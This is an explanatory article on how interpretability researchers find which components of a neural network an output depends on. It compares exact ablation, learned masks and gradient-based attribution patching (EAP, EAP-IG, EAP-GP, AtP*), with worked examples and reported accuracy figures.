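# Learned random ablation masks and gradient scores for finding which parts of a neural network matter

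## What does it mean for a component to be necessary for an output?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of it begins by asking which parts of the network a particular output depended on. Researchers usually test this causally, by disabling a part, running the network again and checking whether the output has changed. Modern networks have too many parts, and vastly too many combinations of parts, to test every removal, so researchers use shortcuts. Gradient methods estimate the effect of a removal from the local slope of the network's output. Stochastic masking methods run the network many times with randomly sampled removals and learn from the results which parts can be removed. Both kinds of method rely on the same few definitions and on an idea of necessity that is more complicated than it looks.

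### Components, edges and circuits

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that became the standard test case in this field, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The prompt comes from Li and Janson (2024), *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested the model on 100,000 such prompts, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

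GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors form the residual stream, a running total that every later stage adds to. The network has 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention block consists of 12 heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. Without them, the vector at the final "to" could contain no information about John. The MLP processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

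A component is any part of the network that one can remove separately, such as a head or an MLP. Every component adds its output to the residual stream and receives the sum of what earlier components added, so a head in layer 9 gets the output of a head in layer 2 directly. This kind of direct connection is called an edge. Researchers commonly count three edges into a head from each earlier component, because a head uses its input to compute a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Most of them run from one head to another, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 of these.

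A circuit is a small set of components or edges that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for indirect object identification. Some of these heads detect that a name (here "Mary") has occurred twice. Others pass that information to the final position, where "name mover" heads copy the other name.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats choosing how finely to divide the network as a separate step, completed before any search begins. At a coarse level, GPT-2 small has 24 components, one attention block and one MLP per layer. Splitting the attention blocks into heads gives 144 heads. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counts each MLP neuron and each channel of each head separately, which gives 46,080 components in a model with the same architecture.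 *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports about 590,000 edges on this task when each token position is treated separately.

It is also possible to cut up the weights instead of the units that the architecture supplies. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write a weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

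W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The decomposition splits the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how much of a direction v the input contains and adds that amount of a direction u to the output. In the attention layers, a subcomponent typically spans several heads, so subcomponents are not simply subdivisions of heads.

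A finding can look quite different depending on whether it describes blocks, heads or neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes all three together in one model. In one layer of a Llama model, the attention block survived the pruning with only two of its 32 heads. It is true that this attention block matters, but it is more informative to say that two of its heads do.

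### Ablation and its baselines

To ablate a component is to remove its contribution, wholly or partly, by replacing it with something uninformative. One cannot just leave a gap, because the next component expects a vector of numbers and will compute with whatever it receives. The replacement is the ablation baseline. If *a* is the component's activation and *b* the baseline, the network continues with

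ã = m·a + (1 − m)·b

where m is a number between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the component is intact and at m = 0 the baseline has replaced it entirely; values in between are partial ablations. A mask is the list of these numbers, one for each component. For an edge the formula is the same, but the blend goes only to the component at the receiving end, while all others still get the original. For a subcomponent, m scales the rank-one matrix and the baseline is zero.

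The *a* in the formula is the component's activation in the current run, as Hanna and colleagues note, not a value stored from an undisturbed run. So if earlier components are already off, *a* reflects their absence.

Six baselines are in common use:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a sample of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, drawn at random.
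- Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a matched prompt that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with unrelated names.
- Optimal ablation, the proposal of Li and Janson, uses a learned constant, the one that disturbs the output least on average.
- Gaussian noise ablation adds random noise to the activation instead of replacing it.

The choice has consequences, since a baseline can mislead the rest of the network as well as delete information from it.

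### Measuring the change

We can measure how much an output changed using the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "John" minus "Mary". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on this task. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

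KL divergence compares the whole output distribution. If P is the original network's distribution over next tokens and Q the ablated network's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all tokens y. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate.

Logit difference and KL divergence can give different results. Suppose the network gives "John" a probability of 48% and "Mary" 2%, and an ablation halves both while scaling up all other words evenly. The logit difference stays at about 3.2, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to about 0.14. The ablation matters if one is explaining why the network predicts a name at all, but not if one is explaining its choice between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer the logit difference because it holds other things constant.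 They warn, however, that it can improve merely because an ablation lowered the wrong answer's logit. KL divergence counts any change from the original output as damage, even if the ablation makes the right answer more likely, but it also registers variation that nobody set out to explain.

Such improvements occur with two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the prompts by swapping names. They detected both heads when they measured either logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

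### Necessity, sufficiency and removal in any combination

A component is necessary for an output if ablating it, while leaving the rest of the network alone, changes that output. How large the change has to be is a matter of convention, so the same head could pass one paper's test and fail another's. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a component counts as necessary only if mean ablation brings the gap between right and wrong answers close to zero. Oskin tests whether the predicted token changes, and Conmy and colleagues set a threshold on the KL divergence.

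A component may also help produce an output and still fail every ablation test of necessity. When Wang and colleagues ablated every name mover head at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, supplied the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to a logical OR gate. If either A or B is enough for the output, removing just one changes nothing, so ablating components one at a time misses both. With an AND gate, the output requires both A and B, so removing either one breaks it and the test finds both.

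The opposite experiment starts from a corrupted prompt and restores one component's original activation. It misses the inputs to an AND gate, because restoring input A has no effect while input B is still corrupted. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a greedy search using this kind of restoration can end up with only one of an AND gate's two inputs.

A set of components is sufficient for an output if the network still produces that output when everything outside the set is ablated. Circuit faithfulness is the degree to which the output is preserved. Hanna and colleagues measure it on a scale where 1 is the full network's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified kept 87% of the full network's logit difference.

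Restoring a component's stored activation is an easier test to pass than keeping the component and letting it recompute. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" forward and a neuron that combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's activation alone recovers "Prize", because the stored value already reflects the information the head copied. If one kept only the neuron and corrupted everything before it, the network would no longer produce "Prize".

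Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, and in practice they pick out sets of different sizes. For the median prediction in his model, Oskin had to remove the 13 largest contributors to change the predicted token, but 8 components were enough to produce it with everything else at that position set to zero. Keeping the same number of the largest contributors instead worked on only 7% of predictions. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse imbalance. Ablating the 20 top-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in four models, although the circuits sufficient for the behaviour were often large.

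Sufficient sets are also not unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually succeeded again, but about a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no member in common. A single component may still be necessary in those cases. Removing it leaves at least one of the two sets whole, but a set that suffices when everything else is off may fail when some of the rest is on.

A stricter requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, addresses this gap. Let S be the set of components that are important according to an explanation. Ordinary sufficiency requires the output to stay the same under one mask, which assigns 1 to every component in S and 0 to every other component. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to stay the same under every mask that assigns 1 to the components in S, whatever values between 0 and 1 it assigns to the others. Removing the supposedly unimportant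 components in any combination, fully or partly, must therefore leave the output unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which component A adds 2 to the logit difference and component B subtracts 2. Ablating both with a zero baseline changes nothing, so a circuit that omits both can be fully sufficient. Ablating only B raises the logit difference by 2. Under the stricter requirement both components are important, because the network uses them on this input even though their effects cancel.

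Contributions cancel often enough for this to matter. In the model Oskin studied, the contributions against the predicted token totalled about twenty times the net contribution in its favour. With that much cancellation, there could be many sets of components that are harmless to remove together but harmful to remove in part, although the figure doesn't show that each opposing contribution is matched by a supporting one.

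### The size of the search

If each of n components is either kept or ablated, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and its 32,491 edges give a number of subsets with 9,781 digits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) counts 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a larger model for writing code. If components can also be partially ablated, the number of possibilities is infinite.

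Even a finished circuit is hard to check exhaustively. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it would still behave like the full network after they removed the same heads from both. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. Random subsets, and subsets made up of one whole class of heads, produced only small discrepancies. A greedy search for large discrepancies then found subsets with discrepancies of up to 3.09, on a task where the full network's logit difference is 3.56.

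The most direct compromise is to test edges one at a time. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm does this, working backwards from the output. It replaces an edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures the KL divergence from the full network's output. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, it removes the edge permanently. On a task of completing year ranges ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

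But removing edges one at a time takes more computation as the number of edges grows, and it can stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a small example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Three parts carry the values x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing either copy alone makes the output wrong, so a search that tries single removals keeps all three parts, although the first one suffices.

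Gradient scores avoid the separate runs. A gradient gives the rate at which some measure of the output, L, changes as an activation changes slightly. Attribution patching multiplies that rate by the whole change an ablation would make:

estimated effect = (b − a) · ∂L/∂a

For activations that are vectors, the product is a dot product. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so Hanna and colleagues can score all the edges of a model on a prompt with two forward passes and one backward pass, which saves much computation. However, the score extrapolates along a straight line from the intact network, and it treats each edge as if all the others were in place.

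Learned-mask methods still ablate components, but they use training instead of an exhaustive search to choose which ones. Bhaskar and colleagues attach a trainable mask value to every edge and run the network with the masked activations. They then adjust all the values together to lower the KL divergence from the full network while pushing the number of kept edges towards a target. With a stochastic mask, training learns the parameters of a probability distribution and samples a new mask from it at each step. Many components are then off at the same time, so the measured damage includes backups and cancellations that scoring each component separately would miss. Training finds only one of a vast number of possible masks, with no guarantee that it is the best.

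Attribution patching and mask training both use gradients, so the usual contrast between "gradient-based" and "mask-based" methods is a little misleading. Attribution patching uses the gradient with respect to an activation as the component's score, while mask training uses the gradient with respect to the mask to decide which ablation to try next.

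## How do gradient methods score components, and how accurate are the scores?

### One slope per component

To see where attribution patching goes wrong, one can compare its score with the exact effect of an ablation. Let L be the measure of the output, treated as a function of one component's activation, with everything before that component fixed and everything after it recomputed. Replacing the activation a with the baseline b changes L by L(b) − L(a). Taylor's theorem splits this exact effect into parts:

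L(b) − L(a) = (b − a) · ∇L(a) + ½ (b − a)ᵀ H (b − a) + remainder

Here ∇L(a) is the gradient at the original activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it is exact if L changes linearly from a to b and usually has some error otherwise.

The first term is also a slope with respect to the mask. The blended activation is ã = m·a + (1 − m)·b, so the chain rule gives

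dL/dm = (a − b) · ∂L/∂ã

At m = 1 the blended activation is a, and the slope is the attribution patching score with its sign reversed, because ablation lowers m from 1 to 0. The gradient comes from the intact network, so all the other mask entries are 1 too. The score therefore measures how fast the output changes when one component starts to fade out and every other component stays in place.

Suppose the output depends on one mask entry as y = 4m − m², where m = 1 keeps the component and m = 0 removes it. Removing the component lowers y from 3 to 0. The slope is 4 − 2m, which is 2 at m = 1, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 2. The missing 1 comes from the dropped second-order term, ½ · (−2) · (−1)² = −1.

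Despite this error, attribution patching has the advantage of speed. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, exact ablation takes 32,491 forward passes on each prompt, while attribution patching takes three passes in total. The gap widens with finer components and larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

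### From Skeletonization to attention heads

Gradient scoring is much older than language models. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) wanted to trim unneeded units from small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly took a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they estimated it with a derivative. They multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a removed one, and used minus the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient at 1. They never had to change the coefficient, which they called "just a bit of notational convenience".

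One test used a network with four inputs, only one of which it needed. Two of the other three were partly correlated with the answer, and the connection weights followed these correlations, which made the second input look fairly important. Removing the needed input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other made almost no difference. The gradient score was 0.46 for the needed input and within 0.03 of zero for the rest. It identified the right input but was less than a tenth of the actual increase in error.

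Mozer and Smolensky also found that the scores depended on the error function. With the usual squared error, the slope is almost zero once the network's answers are nearly right. In a network with one hidden unit for a general rule and another for a single exception, squared error made the exception unit look slightly more relevant than the rule unit. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

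Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same kind of slope to attention heads in a translation model and in BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their score for a head h is

I_h = average over inputs of | ∂L/∂ξ_h |

where ξ_h is the head's mask entry and L the loss. This is attribution patching with a zero baseline, so it needs no corrupted run. The absolute value matters because a head can help on some inputs and hurt on others, and without it these effects would cancel in the average. Removing heads in order of this score, lowest first, Michel and colleagues could discard about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance suffered noticeably.

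More surprisingly, this order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one. The two rankings used different quantities, so this result does not show that the slope is more accurate than the effect it approximates. The measured effects were changes in translation quality or accuracy over a whole test set, where gains and losses offset each other, while the slopes averaged absolute changes in the loss, which cannot offset each other. Neither ranking measured the effect of removing many heads at once, as the pruning test did.

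### Edge attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, replaces the zero baseline with the activation from a corrupted prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended it to every edge of a network. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
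2. Run it on the original prompt, store the outputs again and compute a metric such as the logit difference.
3. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the metric at the input of every component.
4. For an edge from component u to component v, subtract u's original output from its corrupted output, and take the dot product of the result with the gradient at v's input.
5. Take the absolute value, average over many pairs of prompts, and keep the k edges with the highest scores.

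One backward pass is enough to score every edge because a component's input is the sum of everything that arrives along its edges. A small change in one edge's activation changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges into the same input share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 445 such inputs: a query, a key and a value for each of the 144 heads, one input for each of the 12 MLPs, and the final output. Scoring the 32,491 edges requires only the gradients of these inputs and 157 stored differences in output.

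The same method works outside transformers wherever layers add their outputs to a shared stream. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a version of EAP on Mamba, a recurrent network, and obtained a sparse circuit. EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum in the intact network, so its gradient there is zero.

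Syed and colleagues then compared their scores with the exact effects of ablation. They used a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, because ablating each of its edges was feasible. The agreement was poor, with estimated effects accounting for only 27% of the variance in exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

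The low slope came almost entirely from scatter. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 implies a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio must be about 1.02, which means the estimated effects varied about as much as the exact ones. An edge with a very high estimate will probably have a smaller effect than estimated, but the figures don't show that halving every score would correct the errors.

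Gradient scores do overestimate the effects of individual outliers. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the largest estimate and moved its activation gradually from the original value to the corrupted one. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so a straight line with the curve's initial slope overestimated the total change. The curve in the example y = 4m − m² bends the same way, but its output falls, so the straight line underestimates the change. Two other outliers had the same shape as the first. All three edges started at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. Syed and colleagues suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input to the network, which may explain the bend.

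### Why poor estimates can still give a useful ranking

Despite these errors, EAP did better overall than the greedy search ACDC at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC actually ablates each edge it tests, which takes a separate forward pass. The number of edges, and so of passes, grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues say.

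The comparison covered three tasks: indirect object identification, completing year ranges and completing Python documentation. Each threshold gives a count of the known circuit's edges that a method kept and a count of the other edges it kept by mistake. The area under the resulting curve summarises performance at all thresholds. For a ranking like EAP's, it is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. EAP had the largest area on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.

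This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. Badly overestimating an edge with EAP doesn't worsen the result if the edge belongs in the circuit. On indirect object identification, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The scores could therefore be inaccurate and still separate most of the relevant edges from the thousands that hardly matter.

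Better estimates of each edge's effect would not fix some of ACDC's weaknesses. Each decision depends on the edges ACDC has already deleted, so if two edges can stand in for each other, the search may delete whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models on a copying task. Repeated runs produced different sets of edges that performed the task about equally well. A comparison with one circuit found by hand would unfairly penalise some of these alternatives. This could explain part of EAP's advantage, although nobody has measured how much.

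It also makes the recovery of known circuits a rather weak test, since a few missing edges can ruin a circuit that is otherwise almost right. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification, and its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding circuit for year ranges reached 51%.

On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than running EAP alone.

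### Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

The obvious way to reduce the Taylor error is to use the slope at more than one point. For y = 4m − m², the slope falls from 4 at m = 0 to 2 at m = 1, and its average over that interval is 3, exactly the change that removal causes. This holds for any smooth function, however curved, because adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change:

L(b) − L(a) = (b − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇L(a + t(b − a)) dt

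Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used this identity in 2017 to develop integrated gradients, a method for scoring a network's inputs. In practice, people approximate the integral by averaging over a few evenly spaced points.

Applied to one component at a time, integrated gradients converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. But each component then needs its own series of runs, which removes the speed advantage that motivated gradient scores. With ten points per component, ablating the component would usually be faster. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the compute needed for heads in models of 8 billion parameters or more at about 25 GPU-days per task.

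EAP-IG, the version that Hanna and colleagues developed for circuits, avoids this extra computation by following a different path. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and original prompts, runs the whole model on each blend, and averages the gradients at each component's input. It then multiplies the average by the same difference in activations that EAP uses. Five blends were enough in their experiments, so scoring all the edges took about five times as long as with EAP. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, which EAP cannot, because the blended prompts give nonzero gradients for it.

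However, the identity above no longer applies to a single edge. Changing the input changes every component's activation, so the gradient is averaged over networks in which everything has moved part of the way towards the corrupted prompt. Exact ablation of one edge leaves all the other edges as they were. Adding more blends makes the average more precise but does not remove this mismatch.

Suppose an output needs two components, so that y = m₁m₂, where each mask entry is 1 if its component is intact and 0 if it is removed. Removing the first component lowers y from 1 to 0. Plain attribution patching gets this exactly right, because the slope with respect to m₁ at the intact network is 1. If both entries move together from 0 to 1, that slope equals m₂ at every point on the path, so its average is only ½. Averaging along a shared path can therefore introduce an error from the interaction between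 components, even as it corrects the error from one component's curvature.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with exact effects, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods' errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP did. Its ranking agreed better with exact ablation only for up to about the 50 highest-scoring edges.

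These results are compatible because the statistics weight edges differently. A few edges with very large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, which also ignores any constant factor between the two sets of scores. The overall ranking mostly reflects thousands of edges whose effects are close to zero. The top-ranked edges matter most for building a small circuit, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. But on indirect object identification, with logit difference as the metric, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact effects quickly passed 0.8.

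The integration itself is probably not what helps. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just the gradients from the original prompt and the fully corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat this shortcut on only one of the six tasks, subject–verb agreement. In the example y = 4m − m², averaging the two end slopes, 4 and 2, also gives exactly 3.

### Recent measurements of accuracy

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that accuracy varies widely between models and tasks. In the broadest test, Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact replacement on 14 model-task pairs, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of exact effects. The table groups their results by task.

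| Task | Combinations tested | Error of attribution patching | Error of integrated gradients, per component, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5 | 15–22% | 3–17% (4 combinations) |
| Completing year ranges | 4 | 7–44% | 25–33% (2 combinations) |
| Recalling facts | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% (3 combinations) |

Zhang and Wang swapped names for indirect object identification, but for the other two tasks they replaced a token with a random one from the vocabulary, which can push activations much further from their normal values. The poor accuracy of gradient scores on factual recall may therefore be due to the random replacement rather than the task itself.

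Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the second-order term, specifically to the response of the later network rather than to curvature at the component itself. The name-swap results support the idea that curvature is the main problem. In GPT-2, for example, integrated gradients reduced the error from 18% to 3%. The factual results are harder to explain this way. In Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 69% to 64%, although integrated gradients for a single component should converge to the exact effect. Perhaps the output changes too abruptly along the path for ten points to capture, or the estimate and the measurement describe slightly different interventions.

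Here too, the rankings were more accurate than the magnitudes. Zhang and Wang used Kendall's τ to measure agreement in order, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so about 68% to 86% of pairs of components were in the right order. τ was highest for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, where the error in the largest effects was 52%.

Some other comparisons found almost no correlation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and exact effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on indirect object identification. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5.

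Both studies scored large pieces of a network, either whole MLPs or whole layers. Kramár and colleagues cite Nanda's conjecture that attribution patching works less well on such pieces, because replacing more of the network at once makes a nonlinear response more likely. The failures in GPT-2 Large and π0.5 fit this conjecture, but agreement was near-perfect in GR00T N1.7, so size can't be the whole explanation. It is hard to know whether the scores are accurate for a given model without running some exact ablations on it.

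*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that, in a small illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error in the gradient scores. A component's error tended to be similar across prompts for the same task, often with the same sign, so averaging over more prompts would not remove it.

Kramár and colleagues recommend shortlisting components by gradient score and then measuring their effects exactly, starting with the highest score. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, this found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, including exact ablation in random order and ablation of random groups. Exact measurement corrects overestimated scores, but a component whose score is too low may never reach the shortlist. In Zhang and Wang's example, GPT-2 on indirect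 object identification, the 20 highest-scoring heads included 19 of the 20 with the largest exact effects. The missing head, head 11 in layer 4, had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

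## When do gradient scores mislead, and can they be repaired?

Gradient scores that are too low do the most harm, because they can keep a component off the shortlist for exact ablation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists sensitivity as a minimal requirement for methods that score a model's inputs, meaning that any feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero score. Attribution patching can fail this requirement even for a component that produces almost all of the output.

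### Saturation

Suppose a component's activation x affects the output as y = 1 − exp(−5x), with x = 1 in the intact network and a baseline of 0. Removing the component sets x to 0 and lowers the output by 0.993. But at x = 1 the function has saturated, meaning that it has flattened out near its maximum, and its slope is only 5 · exp(−5) ≈ 0.034. Attribution patching therefore predicts a fall of 0.034, about a thirtieth of the true fall.

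Attention saturates easily. For each token, a head computes an attention score, the dot product of a query with that token's key, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight p follows an S-shaped curve as its score changes, with slope p(1 − p). If p is 0.999 and the replacement key lowers the score by 10, the weight falls by 0.956, to 0.043. Multiplying the slope of about 0.001 by 10 gives an estimated drop of only 0.01. The estimate is just as poor for a token whose weight would rise from 0.001 to 0.957. In the middle of the curve, the gradient overestimates the change instead. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so lowering the score by 10 gives an estimated drop of 2.5, but the weight can fall by at most 0.5.

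Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country. Many queries and keys with large exact effects ranked low by gradient score. Replacing one of these often changed an attention weight substantially.

Their repair is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from that point on:

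estimated effect = (new weights − original weights) · ∂L/∂(weights)

In the example, the first factor is now the true drop of 0.956. For queries, the recomputation takes about as much work as the network's ordinary attention calculation. Each key affects the weights at every later position, so computing a separate softmax for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. This can be reduced to the square of the length, because changing one token's attention score leaves the ratios between all the other weights unchanged, so that token's new weight determines the rest. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as linear.

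EAP-IG instead handles saturation by averaging slopes over several blends of the two prompts. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this averaging addresses the known problem of flatness at the original prompt. For y = 1 − exp(−5x), the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, but an estimate from only a few points depends on where they are. Points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 give 0.58, while points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.95.

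Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that, for one edge in GPT-2 small, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's path. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most rapidly reduces the squared difference between the current output and the output for the corrupted activation. The method then averages the gradients at these points and multiplies the average by the usual difference in activations.

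EAP-GP found better circuits, at a price. These are the results for GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the edges removed:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object identification | Faithfulness, year ranges | Time for indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of "up to 17.7%", which is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows of the second column. The gain was small on other tasks, such as a test of gender bias (92.7% against 90.8%).

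It is less clear that EAP-GP works for the reason given. On a flat stretch of the path, the slope is near zero because the output is hardly changing, so the flat stretch doesn't itself cause error. The error comes from using only five points, some of which fall on flat stretches. EAP-GP also takes its gradients along a curved path but multiplies their average by the straight-line difference, so the identity that justifies integrated gradients no longer applies. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful, which one wouldn't expect from an approximation that converges to the right answer. EAP-GP is probably best regarded as a heuristic for choosing edges, with good results on six tasks.

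### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

A component affects the network's output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components compute. These two effects often have opposite signs. Suppose that ablating a component lowers the output by 1.00 directly and raises it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total fall of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total fall is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

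Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. This removes any indirect effect that passes through the layer. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the resulting estimates, divided by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. The divisor is L − 1 rather than L because the pass that drops the component's own layer always gives zero.

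In a 12-layer network, the component in the example gets an estimate of 1.00 when GradDrop removes the layer that carries the indirect effect, 0 when it removes the component's own layer, and 0.01 in the other ten cases. The score is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. This equals the true effect only because of the numbers chosen here, and GradDrop does not generally recover exact effects. But the component's score is now ten times what it was before, so it has a better chance of reaching the shortlist.

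To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect of each neuron in Pythia-12B by its total effect. The three badly underestimated neurons whose estimates GradDrop improved most had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

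### How well AtP* works

AtP*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, combines the exact attention weights with GradDrop. They tested it on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were MLP neurons in some tests and the query, key, value and output of each head in others, always with a separate component for each token position.

The prompt pairs ranged from carefully matched to unrelated. One pair asked for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, a second was an indirect object identification problem, and a third was two unrelated fragments of text. One larger set had 120 pairs for indirect object identification, and another had 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". The metric was the negative log probability of the right token.

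Plain attribution patching already needed fewer forward passes than exact ablation to find the most important components, and AtP* improved on it. On the Barcelona prompt, recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components. The paper plots exact rank against estimated rank but gives no overall figure for how many fewer components AtP* missed. Lowering the target from all of the important components to 90% of them showed that AtP* still missed only a small minority.

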